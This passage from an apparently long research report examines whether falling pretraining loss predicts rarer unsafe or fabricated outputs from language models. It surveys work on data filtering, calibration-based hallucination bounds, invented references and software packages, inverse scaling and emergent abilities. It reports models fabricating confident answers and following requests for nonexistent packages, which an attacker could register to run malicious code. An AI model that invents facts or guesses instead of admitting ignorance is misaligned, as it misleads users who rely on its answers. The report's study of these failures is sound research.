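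The choice of questions may have biased this result. While writing the questions, the researchers tried many of them on GPT-3 and dropped most of those it answered correctly, which favors questions that a large model gets wrong. As a control, they changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better than smaller ones on these. That supports imitation as the cause, since a general weakness in answering questions would have affected the trivia too.

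The downward trend did not last. On a multiple-choice version with no worked examples in the prompt, Hoffmann and colleagues reported 43.6% for Chinchilla and 29.5% for Gopher. Chinchilla had the lower loss, and neither model had been through post-training, so in this case better prediction came with more truthful answers. One plausible reason is that text also contains corrections, and a better predictor may predict that the right answers will follow a list of questions about popular myths. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base version of GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test, and the large gain came after post-training.

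The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest, collected other tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the 11 winning tasks in *Inverse Scaling*. In one, the model must end a famous saying with an unusual word. Larger models have memorized the saying better, so they are more likely to give the familiar ending, which is a good prediction for ordinary text but violates the instruction. Other tasks include misleading examples in the prompt, or an easier question that resembles the real one.

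Many of these trends also reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested models of up to 540 billion parameters, trained with about five times as much computation as those in the contest. Performance still declined with size on only four of the 11 tasks. It fell and then recovered on six, and improved throughout on one. A forecast based on the smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction for most of the tasks. Both reversals are evidence against a general rule that better predictors become less truthful or less obedient, but they don't support the opposite rule.

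### Changing the harmful share of the data

If a model inherits its unsafe rate from its data, a developer can try to make the third premise true by removing unsafe text. Developers commonly do this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering sexual content and sensitive personal information out of the pretraining data. But filters miss some material. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) cites earlier work that found harmful examples even in collections selected for educational value.

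Experiments that deliberately vary the share of harmful text in the training data show that it has little effect on average loss. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They trained each version twice with different seeds and measured loss on a separate collection of web pages. The table compares the clean models with those whose data was 10% 4chan. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100. "Polite prompt" means an instruction to be respectful, and DPO is a post-training method that uses pairs of better and worse replies.

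| Training data | Treatment | Loss (nats) | RealToxicityPrompts | Toxigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 2.60 | 31.15 | 41.40 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 2.62 | 46.08 | 49.50 |
| Clean | Polite prompt | 2.62 | 31.00 | 32.12 |
| 10% 4chan | Polite prompt | 2.62 | 24.84 | 29.07 |
| Clean | DPO | 2.71 | 29.67 | 38.86 |
| 10% 4chan | DPO | 2.73 | 13.02 | 27.45 |

Adding the forum text raised the loss by 0.02 nats, less than 1%, but raised toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts by almost half. Three rows have the same loss of 2.62 but toxicity scores of 25, 31 and 46. Only the losses in the two untreated rows are pretraining losses, but those rows are enough to show that a very small change in loss can accompany a large change in behaviour.

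After DPO, the order reversed, and the model that had seen 4chan was less than half as toxic on RealToxicityPrompts as the clean one. Li and colleagues suggest that exposure gives a model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which later training can suppress with less effect on other abilities. In support, they found that simple classifiers detected toxic text somewhat more accurately from the internal activations of a model trained with 4chan. The models were small and the forum text extreme, so the result doesn't show that 10% 4chan data would suit larger models.

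*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compared models trained with and without viral sequences. Filtering raised the loss on non-viral proteins by less than 0.006 nats. On viral proteins, the gap kept growing. Over the last 50,000 training steps, the unfiltered model's loss fell by 0.037 nats, while a filtered model's fell by only 0.010. Viral sequences made up 3% of the validation set, so if every sequence counts equally, that extra gap of 0.027 nats adds only about 0.0008 to the gap in average loss. A developer would have to measure the loss on viral sequences separately to notice it.

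Filtering works better for some harms than for others. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents that contained certain terms from research on dangerous pathogens. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about such research fell from 43% to 35%, where guessing gives 25%. On a harder version that did not show the options together, it fell from 36% to 24%, about chance. The average over four general benchmarks fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%. These tests measure what a model knows, which limits the harm it can do unaided, but they don't measure how often it would offer that knowledge. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt supplied it.

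Earlier experiments with filtering toxic text had been less successful, and some of the resulting assistants were easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. A model can be rude without having learned any particular fact. They offer this explanation as speculation, but it fits the results so far.

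A developer who aims only for low loss may have a reason not to filter training data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters reached its lowest loss, 3.37 nats, on unfiltered web text. Filtered text gave lower loss for small models and short training runs, but unfiltered text overtook it as model size and training increased, and did so earlier for larger models. The filters in that experiment selected for quality, so the result may not apply to safety filters, which usually remove much less.

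A model trained on no unsafe examples can still produce unsafe outputs. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators on data with no unsafe images, and even in the variant with the lowest unsafe rate, 9.6% of the outputs were unsafe. The paper attributes this to the models' ability to combine elements of safe images into an unsafe one. Language models can also combine harmless pieces of text into something that isn't in their training data, though the degree may differ.

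## Fabricated facts and the limits of a well-calibrated model

Fabrication is the kind of unsafe completion that average loss has the best chance of predicting. A model that has learned more facts should predict text better and invent fewer facts. In one simple theory, the two improvements are proportional. Real models depart from that theory because training for prediction rewards a plausible guess wherever a fact is missing. In experiments, even very large models invent much about subjects that their training data seldom covered.

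### When every error comes from ignorance

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analyses a learner that can only memorize. Each training example pairs an item with its correct label, and item i turns up with probability θᵢ. The learner stores every pair, so it makes an error only when a test asks about an item it has never seen. All n training examples miss item i with probability (1 − θᵢ)ⁿ, and the test asks about that item with probability θᵢ. The expected error is therefore

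Eₙ = Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ

This sum is the expected missing mass, the total probability of everything absent from the training data. An item with a one-in-a-million probability has a 37% chance of being absent from a million examples, but only a 0.005% chance of being absent from ten million. The error on any single item falls exponentially, but the total falls more slowly because there are always rarer items to learn.

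Word frequencies and many other quantities roughly follow a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α). Hutter shows that the expected error then falls with the amount of data, n, as the power law n^(−β), where β = α/(1 + α). If α is 1, a hundred times as much data cuts the error tenfold. If α is 0.1, the same increase cuts it by only about a third.

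Hutter counts each error as one unit, but also shows that most other loss functions give the same curve up to a constant factor. In this setting, halving the removable loss halves the errors, so a developer could forecast either from the other. That is the best theoretical case for predicting rare failures from loss. Very low error rates would still be impractical to reach. If errors fell with the exponent of 0.366 that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted for training data, going from one error in ten answers to one in a million would take about 5 × 10¹³ times as much data.

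Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) extend the idea from facts to skills in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not. If the k-th most useful piece helps with a share of text proportional to 1/k^(1+α), and networks learn the pieces in that order, the removable loss after n pieces is proportional to n^(−α). Under these assumptions, a network with lower loss has learned more pieces, including rarer skills.

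They tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each input held 100 random bits and a code for the subtask, and the network had to predict whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Networks learned each subtask fairly abruptly, roughly from the most common to the rarest, while the average loss fell smoothly. Real text fitted the theory less well. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes, which suggests that predicting them draws on many skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training.

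Hutter's power law also depends on the model having to memorize each item separately. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts this case with data built from nested rules, where the error stays high until there are enough examples to reveal the rules, and then drops.

All of this assumes that errors come from ignorance, but many unsafe completions do not. A model needs knowledge to give working instructions for a poison, so learning more can make that failure more likely. Even for fabrication, Hutter's measure does not distinguish between giving no answer and inventing one. In its simplest form, the learner returns "undefined" for an unseen item, and Hutter counts that as an error. A confident invention would count the same, although only the invention misleads anyone.

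### Why a good predictor guesses

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, a model that predicts well must invent facts at a rate set by its training data. Fabrication here means plausible false output, usually called "hallucination". The proof concerns arbitrary facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday.

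The missing mass concerns facts that the data do not contain, but it can be estimated from the facts that appear exactly once, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Suppose the training data contain 1,000,000 statements of fact, and 200,000 of them appear nowhere else in the data. A statement removed at random would then have a 20% chance of being absent from the remaining data. The next statement drawn from the same source should therefore have about a 20% chance of being new. The expected value of this estimate is Hutter's sum with n − 1 in place of n.

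The denominator is the number of statements, including repetitions, not the number of distinct facts. In power-law data, the fraction of distinct facts that appear only once often stays constant as the dataset grows, but those facts make up a shrinking share of all statements.

The proof also relies on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to generated statements by grouping those to which a model gives similar probabilities, then comparing the model's probabilities with the average real probability in each group. Miscalibration is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it lies between 0 and 1.

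In the example, unseen true statements make up about 20% of future text. The model cannot tell them from unseen false ones, so a calibrated model spreads about 20% of its output over both. False statements vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that 20% is fabricated. With probability at least 1 − δ, the exact result is

fabrication rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

M is the share of statements that appear once, n is the number of statements, and e^(−s) is the largest allowed ratio of true statements to false ones. If there are a million false statements for every true one and the confidence level is 99%, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.006, so a perfectly calibrated model fabricates at least 19% of the time. With a miscalibration of 0.05, the lower bound is 14%, and with 0.20, the bound guarantees nothing.

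Minimizing average loss pushes a model towards calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows this by considering all the responses to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. If the model's total probability for that group differs from the real total, multiplying the probabilities in the group by a common factor slightly above or below 1 lowers the loss. Training should therefore remove most of the difference, provided the network can make this adjustment. The argument gives calibration at one threshold, which is weaker than calibration everywhere. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 agree with it, since the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and less so after reinforcement learning.

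A model that admits it doesn't know a fact can have a much higher average loss than one that fabricates an answer. Suppose people always follow the words "her birthday is" with a date, and the model has never seen this person's birthday. If it gives each date a probability of 1/365, its loss on the true date is 5.9 nats, and it states a wrong date 99.7% of the time. If it instead says "I don't know" 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% over the dates, it fabricates only 1% of the time, but its loss rises to 10.5 nats.

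Whether a lower loss means fewer fabrications therefore depends on how the developer lowered it. Training on data that cover more facts shrinks the missing mass, which reduces both the loss and fabrications. Improving calibration on the same data also lowers the loss, but the model still has to guess, and it can fabricate more than before if the earlier model was overly cautious.

### Which facts escape the bound

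Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one fact, that the training data contain no errors, and that the model writes without a prompt. These assumptions simplify the mathematics, and relaxing them would often lead to more false statements. For example, if the training data contain errors, the model can also repeat them.

The most important assumption is regularity, which requires all unseen statements to be equally likely to be true, given the training data. Arithmetic violates it, because a model that has learned the rules can recognize a correct sum it has never seen. Facts about what a person ate for lunch also violate it if that person eats the same lunch every day. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to fabricate such predictable facts.

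The argument also doesn't cover facts that appear many times, because they contribute nothing to M. The paper gives the titles of published articles as an example, since CVs, indexes and other articles repeat them. Models still often invent references, and the paper suggests limited model capacity as one possible cause.

In the sciences, a failure of regularity can be useful. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that the original assumptions leave almost no probability for new true statements. They add a set of candidate statements that existing evidence makes plausible but does not settle. If half of these are true, a model that draws from them should produce one discovery for each fabrication. In materials science and genomics, models made more discoveries when their training data contained more facts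 that appeared only once. A developer who suppressed all statements absent from the training data would lose those discoveries along with the fabrications.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, distinguish whether a model fabricates at all from how often it does. They define innovation as the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Their framework assumes that all training data are true, so a model with no innovation cannot fabricate. If K is the largest possible number of true statements and U is the number of statements outside the training data, any model with some innovation fabricates with probability at least 1 − K/U. This bound holds whether or not the model is calibrated, so making a model badly calibrated does not by itself prevent fabrication.

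That result alone is of little use for forecasting rare failures, because an innovation rate of one in a trillion satisfies it as well as one of 20%. A second result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fabrication rate is at least the innovation rate multiplied by 1 − K/(δU). So when false statements far outnumber true ones, nearly all innovation is fabrication. More data can lower the innovation rate, but it cannot change this proportion much.

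Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. Innovation closely tracked the rate of unacceptable output, but the judges decided only whether each text could be a review, not whether it was true.

### Other sources of error, and tests that reward guessing

The original bound is weak for birthdays because there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, and at 99% confidence the term for that ratio is already 0.82. Kalai and colleagues prove a version that handles such cases and allows for prompts and for the answer "I don't know". If 20% of the training examples are facts that appear once, and the model is calibrated, the new theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 8% with a million examples and 18% with a hundred million. They also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate stays close to 20%, so the guaranteed minimum could not be much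 higher than that.

The new version relates a model's errors in writing to its errors in judging. In the judging test, half the statements are valid and the other half are random errors, and the model labels a statement valid whenever its own probability for that statement exceeds a threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate on this test, minus terms for miscalibration and for the ratio of valid responses to errors. If the model cannot separate the two halves, it will also generate many errors.

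Some errors have nothing to do with rare facts. Asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 wrongly answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Its training data must have included the letter D, but the model works with tokens such as "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts reliably. Other errors come from problems too hard to compute or from prompts unlike the training data.

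Fabrication is avoidable in principle, since a program with a database of answers and a calculator could respond "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants keep guessing partly because of how developers test them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average.

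"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in each question, awarding 1 point for a correct answer and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right would earn −8 points on average. Developers could then compare models without favouring those that guess when unsure.

### Experiments that control how often facts appear

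Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. Their simplest models trained on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. The models learned to predict each entry in a record from the one before it, then generated 10,000 records of their own. As the share of training records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the fabrication rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which may explain why the fabrication rate stayed well below the share of records that appeared once.

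They then fine-tuned four transformers, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on synthetic biographies. Again, the models fabricated less when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. In ordinary training, the models got better at completing prompts about particular people, but their fabrication rate in free writing stayed high.

In one experiment, a model fabricated less even though it matched the data less closely. Near the end of training, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the examples ten times. In the small T5 model, the fabrication rate fell by about 40%, although miscalibration and a coarse measure of KL divergence both rose. Accuracy on prompts stayed about the same. This supports the theory, since a model that favours a few familiar facts produces doubtful ones less often. In the GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased fabrication, while repetition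 at the start reduced it by 8 to 10%, so a developer could not assume that increasing miscalibration would reduce fabrication.

Ignorance does not explain all fabrication either. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial data with no false statements. The facts came in pairs that shared most of their wording, but one fact in each pair appeared up to 100 times as often as the other. The models often gave the common fact's answer to a question about the rare one. For example, when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered "Kim Jong Un" because "North Korea" outweighed "singer".

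This kind of error became more common as models grew. Zhang and colleagues divided the rate at which the common answer displaced the rare one by the rate at which the model recalled the common fact correctly. That ratio rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. The rare facts were in the training data, so counting unseen facts would have missed these errors. But the data were built to make common and rare facts compete, so the result does not show how much ordinary fabrication has this cause.

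### References and software packages in larger models

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service checked the title, authors and other details against databases, and another model judged whether each reference was relevant. The product of the two scores gave a quality between 0 and 1. For the 16 models in the main analysis, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

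quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Model size explained 42% of the variation in quality, and topic frequency another 18%.

Larger models invented fewer references. Among the Llama models, the share of references that the service fully verified rose from 30% at 8 billion parameters to 72% at 405 billion, while the share it could not verify at all fell from 42% to 13%. Larger models also recalled more obscure papers, as the median citation count of correctly recalled papers was 2,419 for the smaller model and 806 for the larger.

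Progress was uneven across topics, which an average over topics would hide. The largest model with a known size, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic. Their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion, but both figures are far larger than the models used for the fit.

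The prompt asked for exactly ten references and forbade any comment, so a model that lacked ten had no way to indicate this. The experiment therefore measures recall when the model must answer. It also uses the number of published works as a stand-in for the unknown training data. One of the researchers co-founded the checking service, though its ratings matched those of human reviewers 94% of the time and it never marked an invented reference as real.

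Programming requests allowed a clearer test of whether models refuse. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 models 270 impossible requests and 91 similar ones that had solutions. Some of the impossible requests contradicted themselves or a mathematical result, and others named a plausible software package or feature that did not exist. The models, which had 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, produced ungrounded code for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. Another model judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a test set.

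| Kind of impossible request | Fabrication, models up to 7 billion parameters | Fabrication, models of 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematically impossible or contradictory | 84% | 32% |
| Plausible but nonexistent package or feature | 88% | 61% |

The difference fits the distinction between systematic and arbitrary facts. A model can work out that two requirements conflict, but it is much harder to work out that nobody has published a package called "dotenv-vault-lite", because the name follows the same pattern as real ones. When asked to use it, 16 of the 17 models complied, and the largest supplied installation commands and a security tip. An attacker who registers such a name can run malicious code on the computer of anyone who follows those instructions.

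Differences in prompt wording explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, while differences between models explained 15%. Models caught 86% of misspelled package names but fabricated code for 94% of fictional names that were spelled normally. Dasu and colleagues recommend checking names against the registry, which works for a model of any size.

Neither experiment measured pretraining loss, and most of the tested models had been through post-training. Together, the experiments show that increasing model size reduces some kinds of fabrication much more than others. If loss falls with size as it usually does, the same drop in loss accompanies a large improvement on contradictory requests and a small one on invented packages.

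### Errors that lead to further errors

Long answers add another difficulty because a model continues from its own mistakes. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked individual claims in long answers from three model families. As the Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, the chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% to 29%. But an unsupported claim raised the chance that the next claim would be unsupported, by a factor of 1.08 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model.

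Those factors imply that after an error, the next claim was also wrong about 80% of the time in the smaller model and 50% in the larger. The larger model was still more reliable in both situations. Its errors clustered, so one visible error is a stronger warning about the rest of the answer.

Answers also became less accurate as they went on. On the LongFact++ test, the fitted error rate for the smallest Qwen3 model rose from 63% at the start of an answer to roughly 72% at the end, a relative increase of 14%. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 11% to roughly 28%, a relative increase of 153%. The paper's claim that bigger models are less reliable therefore holds for the growth of errors within an answer, but the overall share of supported claims rose with model size, from 37% to 75%.

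Average loss cannot measure this effect because it scores only predictions that follow real text. Multiplying a per-claim error rate by the number of claims would give the right average number of errors only if the rate included claims from the later parts of long answers. A forecast based on opening claims would be too low, and in these tests the proportional shortfall was usually greater for larger models.

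## Whether behaviour changes smoothly as loss falls

A developer has to extend a trend from existing models to forecast the failures of one not yet trained. The fourth premise is that such trends continue because behaviour changes smoothly with loss. Most of the evidence comes from abilities such as arithmetic and answering exam questions. It supports the premise for some abilities when the extrapolation is short, but others stay at chance level until loss falls below a threshold. Rare failures are even harder to forecast, because when a very low rate rises smoothly, the failures can seem to appear suddenly.

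### Abilities missing from smaller models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Researchers cannot predict from chance-level scores how large a model must be before scores start to rise.

GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition until it reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA, a Google model, did so until it reached 68 billion. On TruthfulQA, smaller Gopher models did no better than guessing, but the largest scored more than 20% above random.

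A flat curve can also mislead experts about what a model type can do. In one test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed this test at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be responsible. PaLM, which has the same general design, later succeeded at 540 billion parameters.

### Sharp scores from smooth probabilities

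Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens and earns a point only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with the same probability, the chance of a perfect answer is that probability raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of each correct token | Loss per answer token (nats) | Chance of a perfect ten-token answer |
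|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |

The first two columns change steadily, while the third stays near zero and then climbs. A model produces a particular n-token answer with probability exp(−nℓ), where ℓ is its average loss per token on that answer.

A small fall in loss per token can make a long answer much more likely. If a model's loss on a specific 200-token harmful answer is 0.10 nats per token, the model will produce that answer about twice in a billion attempts. At 0.05 nats per token, it will do so about once in 22,000 attempts. The probability rises 22,000-fold, but it rises smoothly as the loss falls. These figures use the loss on that one answer, which can move differently from the average loss over all text. Other wordings of the same harmful content would add to the rate.

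Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo supported the argument by rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic with a measure that gives partial credit for each correct token, which made the curves much smoother. They also tested the models on more problems and found that even small models sometimes got the whole answer right, but too rarely for the original, shorter tests to detect.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that partial credit can give a high score to an answer that fails the task. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one token wrong, but the sum is off by 7,000. They also point out that some of the smoother curves use a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. Some tasks, such as translation between French and English and transliteration from phonetic symbols, showed sharp jumps even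 with partial credit.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains that the argument shows only that a smoother measure can make a change more predictable. It does not make all-or-nothing scores wrong, and harm is often all or nothing. A recipe with one wrong step may be useless, so the unsafe rate should count only recipes that work, though a forecaster can also track partial progress.

### Loss as a measure of progress

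Model size is an imperfect measure of progress because a small model trained on plenty of data can outperform a larger one trained on little. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore compared abilities with pretraining loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same corpus with the same tokeniser and architecture, and gave them 12 tests in English and Chinese.

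Models with equal loss scored about the same, whatever their size or amount of training data. On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On a trivia test, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996, where −1 would mean that every fall in loss came with a higher score.

On the other four tests, two of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2 nats. The 28 smaller models that Du and colleagues trained on up to 500 billion tokens scored close to random on all four. A researcher with only those models could have found that loss predicted the other eight scores, but could not have foreseen the threshold on these four.

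For the exam questions, the threshold remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the model's probability for the correct option. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. This score did improve before the threshold, but that could reflect better calibration without any knowledge of the subject. For example, if the four answers are equally common, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% scores 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75.

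This is good evidence that scoring methods do not create all thresholds. However, the figure of 2.2 is specific to the corpus and tokeniser, and the finding about equal loss depends on keeping the training data fixed. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues further trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on Basque, one with 20% English mixed in. The two copies reached almost the same perplexity on Basque text, but only the one trained with English suddenly gained eight points on multiple-choice tests. Berti and colleagues treat this as contradicting Du's result, but the two results are compatible because the copies had different training data.

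### Text that becomes more likely before it becomes less likely

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) had reached a similar conclusion about loss in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, using OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Perplexity predicted performance on 74 multiple-choice tasks better than model size or training computation did. They also came closer to measuring fabrication, because they looked for passages to which small models assign higher probability than large ones do.

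Xia and colleagues had trouble finding passages to which larger models assigned less probability than smaller ones. Larger models assigned more probability to real text, to text with random tokens mixed in, and to the wrong options in multiple-choice tests. The researchers generated suitable passages by subtracting a 30-billion-parameter model's next-token probabilities from those of the 125-million-parameter model. These passages were grammatical but had little connection to the real world, and the researchers described them as hallucinated.

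Early in training, models of every size gave these passages of fluent nonsense increasing probability as loss fell. The larger models later made the passages less likely as loss kept falling, but the smallest model never did. A forecast from early training, or from the smallest model alone, would have wrongly predicted that the probability would keep rising in the larger models.

The perplexity of these passages also tracked overall perplexity less closely than the perplexity of text generated in more ordinary ways did. The experiment scored fixed passages and did not count how often each model would write something similar, so it is only indirect evidence about fabrication rates. But it shows that a kind of bad output can depend on loss in a regular way without falling steadily as loss falls.

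### Training runs that differ by chance

Researchers usually train one model of each size, so a jump between two sizes may partly reflect luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers at each size, changing only the seed, the random number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

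At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some networks having learned a method that worked for longer numbers and the others mostly failing. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful networks generally rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one network per size could have seen either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds.

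The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. There was also a real threshold, since no network succeeded until it had at least three layers, or two attention heads per layer (the components that let a transformer compare tokens). Some succeeded at that size, but success became the most common result only at larger sizes.

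An experiment with language models that needed less compute gave similar results. The researchers took Qwen2.5 models, reset their final layers to random values 80 times, and trained each version on news text mixed with exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model failed to answer in the required format. With 10%, they split into two groups, and with more than 20%, they all scored around chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level with 10%.

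If unsafe behaviours form clusters like these, a forecast of the average rate could be correct even though no actual model has that rate. A developer about to train one expensive model would need to know how likely that model is to be in each cluster.

### How far forecasts reach

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had found a simple relationship between loss and average performance. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it got worse, reversed direction, jumped, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

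Some irregular trends came from the experimental setup. Performance on a common-sense test reversed direction in one set of models but improved smoothly in another, where the answer choices and other settings were different. A reading test seemed to show no trend when the models covered only a narrow range of losses, but showed a clearer one when they covered a wider range. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on computer code instead of web pages, the training corpus that had seemed better for one task became the worse one. A developer could therefore find a reliable trend for a particular failure, but can't assume that one exists.

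By contrast, Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of more than 5,000 models, which found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. Performance sometimes fell as models grew. Averaging over so many models can smooth out jumps in individual families, so this result does not rule out Du's thresholds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the sudden emergence of abilities as contested.

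Pass rates are closer to unsafe rates than multiple-choice scores are, because the model has to write the answer itself. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a mathematics problem, averaged over problems. If success meant an unsafe completion, this would be the aggregate risk from asking the same question k times. Using the Pythia models, they fitted

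−ln(pass rate) = F + K/Cᵅ

where C is the training computation and F, K and α are constants fitted separately for each k. They then hid the most expensive model, which had 12 billion parameters, and predicted its pass rate from cheaper ones.

For one attempt or a hundred, the forecasts became reliable once the fit included models with at least about 1/100 of the target model's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include models with at least about 1/30. Fits that used only models below these thresholds gave larger errors and unstable constants.

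The fitted constants also apply only to similar models. With one attempt per problem on school-level problems, F was about 2, which implies that the pass rate could not exceed roughly 14%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model with different data and post-training, reached 96.4% on the same benchmark, according to Berti and colleagues.

A third kind of forecast used the probability that each model gave to a written reference solution. Its constants stayed stable even when the fit used only models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target, but its final predictions were only about as accurate as the others. A safety forecast could similarly use the probability of a known harmful answer, which researchers can calculate even in models that almost never produce it. However, the experiment covered only one target model and 128 mathematics problems from each of two benchmarks, and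 the models had not been trained to refuse such problems.

Researchers also disagree about how small models can be and still yield reliable scaling laws. Earlier reviews found scaling laws unreliable when based on models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues (2026) found regular trends in models with 4 to 34 million parameters after tuning them thoroughly. One reason small models need more tuning is that good settings are rarer. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Lourie and colleagues still warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss, and they recommend small experiments mainly for learning how a design behaves as it is scaled up.

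Even a good loss forecast may not be accurate enough to predict the probability of a rare output. An error of 0.03 nats per token in the forecast loss on a 200-token harmful answer would make the answer's predicted probability wrong by a factor of about 400. The standard error on the fitted entropy of text is also 0.03 nats per token.

### Skill and disposition

Some unsafe completions require a skill. A model cannot reliably give working instructions for a dangerous synthesis before it can work out or recall the steps, although it might hit on them by luck. An insult or an invented birthday requires very little. For the failures that do need skill, the unsafe rate on a prompt is

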